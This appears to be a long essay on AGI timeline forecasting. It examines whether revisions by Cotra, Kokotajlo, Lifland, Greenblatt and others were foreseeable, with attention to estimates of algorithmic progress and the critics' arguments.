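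The starting belief must also have been fairly firm. In the example, the forecaster learned slowly because her starting guess carried as much weight as three years of data. If it had carried only three months' weight, she would have moved from 2060 to 2048 after one year. A forecaster can't say both that her original estimate was little more than a guess and that she was right to take years to abandon it. Farmer and colleagues also note that people should learn quickly when changes are short-lived or when the same pattern keeps repeating. Parts of AI progress may be like that. If a measure has doubled every few months many times over, a forecaster doesn't need decades to estimate its rate.

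### How to tell slow learning from slow reaction

The two explanations differ most clearly after a single piece of news. Suppose a report comes out that, properly weighed, should raise a forecaster's credence by 10 points. A slow learner raises it by 10 and then waits for more news. A sluggish forecaster raises it by 5 the first month, by 2 or 3 the next and by 1 the month after, even with no further news. These patterns are hard to distinguish over several years of constant news, but forecasts published every few weeks around a major event could separate them.

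Asking forecasters which way they expect to revise would also help. A slow learner expects her next revision to be zero on average, but someone who expects, on balance, to move her forecast earlier has found a fault in it, as Kokotajlo may have done at the end of 2025.

Forecasts on other subjects could also help distinguish sluggishness from slow learning. A slow learner errs in one direction on a question because of where she started, so on other questions she should err in the opposite direction about as often. Sluggishness is more likely to be a habit. The volunteers' tendency to move too much persisted across the events they forecast, so a tendency to move too little might persist too. Someone with hundreds of resolved forecasts on geopolitics or technology could be tested for sluggishness without waiting for AGI.

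Such a test should separate weak evidence from strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people in an experiment reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, and that betting and financial market data showed the same pattern. AGI forecasters get weak evidence nearly every week and strong evidence perhaps once or twice a year. They could easily overreact to the first and underreact to the second, and an average over all their revisions might not show either error.

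The swings of 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern at least as well as they fit a simple tendency to update too slowly. Greenblatt may have been right to revise his forecast both times, given what he knew. But if he misjudged the mild disappointments of 2025, he probably revised too much rather than too little.

The METR report of 5 November 2026 is a good opportunity to check whether forecasters update too slowly after strong evidence. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts sharply five days later. If its next few updates move the dates earlier again solely because of that report, the November revision was too small.

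## Could the revisions have been foreseen at the time?

These records are too short to settle whether the revisions were predictable, but what people had written before each revision may help. Evidence counts only if it predates the revision and suggests whether the forecast would move earlier or later. A reason to distrust a forecast isn't enough, because it doesn't help predict which way the forecast will move.

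The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers and had spent her time on the wrong parts of her model. Astral Codex Ten now credits him with finding the weakness in her forecast. But he concluded only that readers should trust the numbers less, which gave them no reason to prefer a forecast of 2040 to one of 2060.

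In hindsight, it is easy to pick out the people who were right, so a fair search has to include the evidence that pointed the other way.

### The speed of algorithmic progress

In his 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traced most of the error in Cotra's report to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200%, a tripling every year. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were close. With all three factors combined, the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that gap.

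Alexander took the comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's version of the model against Epoch's numbers. With those numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

Cotra's main source in 2020 was a study of image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown started from AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. They retrained later designs until each recognised photographs as well as AlexNet did, and counted the computation this took. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The result doesn't depend much on how long AlexNet was trained. If its training had stopped early, at almost the same accuracy, the factor would have been 30 and the halving time about 17 months.

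The same paper contains several other rates, and Cotra also had Paul Christiano's summary of a 2013 study of six fields of computing.

| Estimate | Time for the required computation to halve | Efficiency at the end of a year, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | About 30 months | 1.3 times |
| Image recognition, AlexNet's level | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Image recognition, a higher level | 17 months | 1.6 times |
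| Machine translation | 4 to 6 months | 4 to 8 times |
| Commercial optimisation software, over 21 years | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| Christiano's summary of the 2013 study | 13 to 36 months | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Epoch AI's later estimate for leading AI | About 7.5 months | 3 times |

Cotra's rate was slower than every other rate available in 2020, except at the slow end of Christiano's range. She chose it deliberately, because researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, but nobody can measure progress towards training a transformative model until one exists. Improvements would have to carry over from image classifiers or language models. The task might also have several partly separate components, such as vision, language and movement, each needing its own advances. Cotra said there was massive room for judgment here and expected many readers to choose a different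 number.

Her reasons were sensible, but Hernandez and Brown had given a reason for the opposite adjustment in the paper she was using. Their method measures how much less computation it takes over time to do something AI can already do, so it misses the progress that first made the thing possible. They guessed that scaling up an older game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation. They suggested that efficiency might often improve faster before AI achieves something for the first time, which applied to transformative AI because nobody had achieved it yet.

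They were also unsure whether their findings would generalise, because they had data on only a few tasks, all of which had attracted heavy investment and seen clear progress. They thought some reasoning tasks might show only small gains. The translation figures look more relevant than the image ones, since GPT-3 was a language model. But both translation comparisons ended with the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, so they may both reflect the same advance.

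The evidence available in 2020 supported a faster rate than Cotra's, but not one nearly as fast as Epoch's. Leaving the 16 months unadjusted would have closed only about 30% of the gap between the two. The geometric mean of the yearly gains for images and for translation is almost exactly three, the rate Epoch later found, but the agreement is probably luck, and someone who didn't already know that rate would have had little reason to choose that average.

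An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress compounds over time. After ten years, the compute needed for training falls by a factor of 16 at Cotra's rate, about 180 at the AlexNet rate, and 59,000 at Epoch's. Cotra also capped the total improvement, at a factor of about 1,000 for her medium-horizon anchor. At Epoch's rate, algorithms would reach that cap in a little over six years. A faster rate under the same cap would have raised her probabilities for the 2020s and 2030s more than it moved her median.

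Alexander partly excuses the error because the relevant research came too late for Cotra to use in 2020. It showed that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

By August 2022 she had less excuse. Under her post announcing the revision, one reader reported hearing that newer data showed efficiency doubling every year, and another pointed out the faster rates for translation. One of her seven reasons for revising was that investment and help from AI would make algorithms improve faster than her trend line, but none of the seven was a new measurement of how fast they were already improving. Anyone who read the comments therefore had some reason, though based on second-hand evidence, to expect her next revision to move the forecast earlier too.

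### What the critics predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued about AI dates since the 1990s, presented his objections in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. The main one was that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn little about one from the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

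One of Yudkowsky's arguments satisfies both rules. If the computation needed for a task halved every two or three years, algorithms became only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. A team using 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should then have been able to match anything AI could do in 2021, and 8 to 16 times the computation AlphaGo used should have been enough to play professional-level Go. Yudkowsky found this absurd because researchers in 2006 could barely train a network more than a few layers deep.

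This argument is close to the point about older game-playing systems in Cotra's own source, and implies that she had assumed too slow a rate. She could have replied that she treated breakthroughs, which turn an impossible training run into a feasible one, separately from steady improvement. Still, the argument was public and checkable, addressed the input that mattered most, and appeared before her revision.

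Yudkowsky also argued that knowledge mostly accumulates, so people will find cheaper ways to build AGI than the cheapest one known today. That is true, but Cotra's model already included falling costs. His imaginary opponents point out that the same reasoning would have led Moravec in 1988 to expect strong AI before 2010. Yudkowsky himself still owned a T-shirt painted with "Singularity 2005" and had once called 2020 the most realistic estimate.

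He gave this objection some weight and retreated to the narrower position that biological estimates are very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, and that his own separate model implied Open Philanthropy's dates were too late. But he offered few numbers. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten review, found nothing closer to a date than his even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which was not entirely serious.

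Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050 fitted the rule. The rule was a fair reason to be suspicious of thirty-year forecasts, since thirty years is a comfortable number to choose. But it predicted that by 2022 her median would move later, to about 2052, and she moved it earlier, to 2040.

He was less accurate about deep learning itself. He suspected that if developers scaled up the GPT design to the size of a brain, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten reports that scaling has mostly continued to work and that the new paradigm he expected has not appeared.

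Alexander still gives him credit for a more general argument. AGI could arrive before 2050 because deep learning succeeds quickly, or because researchers find something better in the meantime. Suppose Cotra's route has a 15% chance of success by 2036 and some unforeseen route has an independent 10% chance. Together they give

1 − (0.85 × 0.90) = 23.5%

A model of only one route to AGI gives too low a probability unless the forecaster adds something for the other routes. Cotra's own forecast in 2020 was almost the same as her model's, so either she added very little or her doubts about the model offset what she added.

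Kokotajlo was a friendlier and more precise critic. He called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, and disputed her numbers rather than her method. He thought she had set the training requirement for 2020 much too high and worried that it would fall faster than she projected. He made this case in a series of posts, nearly all written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, so he already expected a much earlier date than she did. Among the critics, he came closest to predicting her revision for the right reasons.

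Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He noted that her model was overconfident because it used fixed growth rates, even though the rates were uncertain and could change. But he had two more years of data than she did, so his judgment is weak evidence of what she could have known in 2020.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

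The argument resumed in December 2025. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited people to dispute his view that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had held badly reasoned AI timelines. He believed that these timelines had controlled funding and that their supporters had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. In the discussion that followed, he said that his 2021 essay was clearly correct in retrospect and had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy.

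Kokotajlo replied that his work on short timelines built on Cotra's. As he remembered it, he had changed the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people must be choosing inputs to fit an intuition they already had. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

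His November 2020 forecast supports his memory of the date, but it can't show whether the model or the intuition came first. Yudkowsky's objection also weakens the case against Cotra a little, because if her model could yield either date, running it in 2020 was not enough to predict which way she would later revise her forecast.

Another participant defended Open Philanthropy, arguing that the report had not claimed great confidence and that many people in the movement expected AGI even later at the time. Cotra had also shortened her dates within two years, which suggested that she could learn. The participant added that footnotes in the 2020 report mentioned that advisers she respected expected AI sooner, for specific reasons related to the horizon length. If that is right, Cotra already knew some of the arguments for her revision when she published, but gave them less weight than she did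 later.

A comment on the LessWrong version of the post suggests that the public record may leave out other early warnings. The commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. They wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, seven years later, of people the commenter would not name. It shows at most that some insiders took early dates seriously, and not what evidence they had.

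### Reasons to expect later dates

There were also credible reasons to move dates later, and some of them were correct. Someone who read only these critics would have expected every revision to move the date earlier.

The growth in training costs could not last. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the largest training runs used 300,000 times as much computation in 2018 as in 2012, an increase of about eightfold each year. Better chips account for only about an eightfold increase over the whole period, so nearly all the growth came from spending more and using more chips at once. By Cotra's original figures, training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $1 million. If costs had kept growing at the 2012–2018 pace, one run would have cost about $6 billion in 2025 and more than $200 billion in 2027. A reader of her 2022 post suggested that such growth would reach its limit before 2026.

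The growth did slow, to about 3.6-fold a year since 2020 by Epoch's figures, less than half the earlier rate. But the slowdown gave Cotra no reason to move her date later, because she had assumed growth of only about 2.8-fold a year. Someone who had extended the old trend would have had reason to do so.

Training data also seemed likely to run short. Another reader cited an estimate of about 3.2 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) of public text for training language models. Cotra's median transformative model needed 22 trillion data points, and the Chinchilla result had just raised the data requirement for a model of a given size. Someone replied that researchers would find ways around the shortage once it became their main obstacle, but nobody could be sure of that in 2022.

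Governments might have intervened, but Cotra's report did not try to model outside events that could halt AI research. One reader pointed out that states had tightly restricted nuclear power and human cloning, and that chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy to control. If regulation delayed transformative AI by 20 years, every forecast that ignored regulation would be much too early.

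Ideas could also become harder to find. Hernandez and Brown mention that keeping up the growth in chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Private investment in AI start-ups had risen from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, which had probably helped sustain algorithmic progress. If investment levelled off, progress might slow.

AI had also disappointed people in specific fields. Soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, a commenter listed three cases in which he thought people should have moved their AGI dates later but hadn't. Many had expected driverless cars to put lorry drivers out of work within a few years of 2016. AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft, seemed superhuman until its makers corrected its unnaturally fast clicking. OpenAI had tried hard to build a system that could prove International Mathematical Olympiad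 problems and failed, yet people took the attempt as a sign of progress.

Another commenter disputed how widespread the optimism about cars had been. In 2016 he had given a 60% chance that driverless taxis would cover about half the commutes within each of about ten large American cities by mid-2023. He found far more people who thought this too optimistic than too cautious, and made several bets on it at even odds. His forecast was wrong, but the error was mild because he had given it only a 60% chance. Investors made a bigger error. Analysts valued the driverless-car company Waymo at $175 billion in 2018, and a later funding round implied a value of about $30 billion.

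How much the delay in self-driving cars should have changed a forecaster's AGI date depends on why the cars were late. If AI in general struggles with rare situations, the delay is a reason to expect every kind of automation later. But if the cars were late because a single driving mistake can kill someone, the delay has little bearing on AI that writes code. AI's failure at mathematics is a good warning against hindsight, because it was a fair reason for doubt at the time, even though AI had solved the hardest problem in that year's Olympiad by August 2026.

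### What the forecasters knew about themselves

Cotra wrote in her report that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any of the model's other three main inputs. This showed that more work on it was likely to change her forecast, but not in which direction, since her estimate could have been too high or too low.

The incentive to revise slowly, which she described in 2022, is more useful for predicting which way her forecast would move. She thought part of her might be holding out for the chance that her original view would be vindicated. Taken alone, this was a reason to move her forecast even earlier immediately.

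But most of her friends and critics expected AI sooner than she did, which pushed her toward earlier dates. She thought this belief helped many of her friends justify having staked their careers on the risks of AI. Her own choices since 2020 also looked better under her new dates than her old ones. She spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI moved fast and hardly any imagining slow ones. She was also less curious than she felt she should be about objections from economists and AI researchers outside her circle. She thought her revision might have brought her close to the median view of the people she spent most time with.

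Social pressure of this kind can make a revision foreseeable without making it right. Suppose a forecaster expects that spending a year among people who forecast earlier dates for AGI will move her own date earlier. If those people know something she doesn't, she should move her date partway toward theirs now rather than wait. If they don't, she shouldn't let social pressure change her forecast, now or a year later.

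Lifland's move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, which he attributes partly to the people around him, is probably an example. According to the AI Futures Project, he had chosen a later date in 2021 because he thought AI safety attracts people who expect AI soon, or makes them expect it. The same reasoning would have given him grounds to discount their influence in 2024. But that influence accounts for at most three of the 25 years by which his date had moved since 2021.

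Social explanations are also too easy to invent. Critics have accused forecasters of choosing early dates because they hope to live to see AGI, and late ones to sound respectable to funders. One reader who suspected pressure at Open Philanthropy admitted that the suspicion was worryingly hard to disprove. Unless forecasters report a social influence themselves, as Cotra and Lifland did, it is weak evidence about which way they will revise next.

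### Cotra's reasons for revising, one at a time

Cotra's seven reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner were not equally foreseeable.

| Reason for the 2022 revision | Could she have known in 2020? | Did it point to earlier dates? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough | Yes | Yes, but less if computing power limits research |
| The first models need not learn new skills efficiently | Partly | Yes |
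| A scaled-up language model might be enough | Yes; she had considered it | Yes |
| Profits and AI researchers would speed up progress | Yes; her report raised the issue | Mostly |
| Scaling kept working | No | Only once it had happened |
| AI beat forecasts on some benchmarks | Mostly no | Only once it had happened |
| Her figure for computation per dollar was too low | Yes, by checking it | Only once checked |

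The idea that AI would speed up AI research was old. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004 why computers should keep improving at the same rate once machines as clever as people could work on them. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because AI would make research faster. Cotra's 2020 report listed the possibility of linking progress to investment in research among its open questions, but did not work out the consequences.

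That link did not have to make her date earlier. A model in which ideas get harder to find and investment stops growing will predict slower progress than a straight line does. Getting an earlier date in 2020 also required judging that AI products would make money and attract more investment.

The argument about learning new skills was less obvious in advance. The first well-known coding models appeared after Cotra's report, and they made it far easier to picture an AI that helps with research even though it learns more slowly than a person. But Kokotajlo and Carl Shulman were already thinking about what models trained only on short tasks could do, and Cotra credits them both.

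Her response to continued scaling is the clearest case of sound updating. She had expected scaling to continue, so she changed her forecast only slightly when it did, and she had no reason to make that small change beforehand. The benchmark results were also mostly new information, although anyone who had read the problems in MATH, as Barnett later did, would have been less surprised by the MATH scores.

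The error in computation per dollar is a different case, because even a forecaster who responds perfectly to news can get a number wrong. Someone could have found the error in 2020 by checking the figure, but before that check nobody had a reason to think the figure was too low rather than too high.

The most foreseeable reasons were also among those Cotra ranked highest. She could probably have made a good part of her 2022 revision in 2020 by thinking harder about arguments she already knew. The share can't be calculated because she did not say how much each reason contributed to the 20-point rise in her probability for 2036.

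The list may also exaggerate how foreseeable the revision was. Cotra spent those two years talking to people who expected AI soon and were good at finding arguments for it. A similar search for neglected reasons to expect later dates might have turned up regulation, limited computing power for experiments, and the supply of data. In 2020 she couldn't know which search would turn up more. The data on algorithmic progress are the strongest evidence against her because she had already found them, without needing either search, and moved away from them.

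### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Few people seem to have predicted the revisions to later dates. Long-standing sceptics such as Erdil don't count, because someone who always expects AGI to arrive late is not predicting that others will push back their dates in a particular year.

Lifland came close to predicting part of the lengthening in 2025, because he had already allowed for errors in his group's model by choosing a later date for the superhuman coder than the model gave. According to the AI Futures Project, he also thought other methods generally gave later dates. If he had allowed enough for the errors, discovering them would not, on average, have moved his forecast further. His allowance was too small, but he had no obvious way to know that before somebody found the errors.

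The other reasons timelines lengthened were harder to foresee. The results of METR's trial surprised even the developers who took part. Greenblatt lowered his forecast because an exceptional jump did not come in 2025, which he could not have known beforehand.

Kokotajlo made the one clear written prediction of the 2026 shortening. At the end of 2025 he said he expected his next revision to move his forecast earlier, and in April it did. A single correct guess about direction is weak evidence, since a coin flip would be right half the time. It matters more that he thought he already had information favoring an earlier date.

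Greenblatt's mistake about large software projects was also partly foreseeable. By 2025 it was well known that AI does better when a computer can check its work, but not how much better. The continued rapid growth of time horizons, by contrast, was new information to anyone who had thought the growth might soon slow.

The November 2026 jump had the shortest public warning, which was Anthropic's own estimate of faster research, published six weeks before METR's report. Some employees of AI companies had been predicting for much longer that AI would soon automate AI research. The AI Futures Project gave them little weight, which was defensible because the employees had reasons to be enthusiastic and outsiders couldn't check what they had seen. But they were also the people most likely to see an acceleration first.
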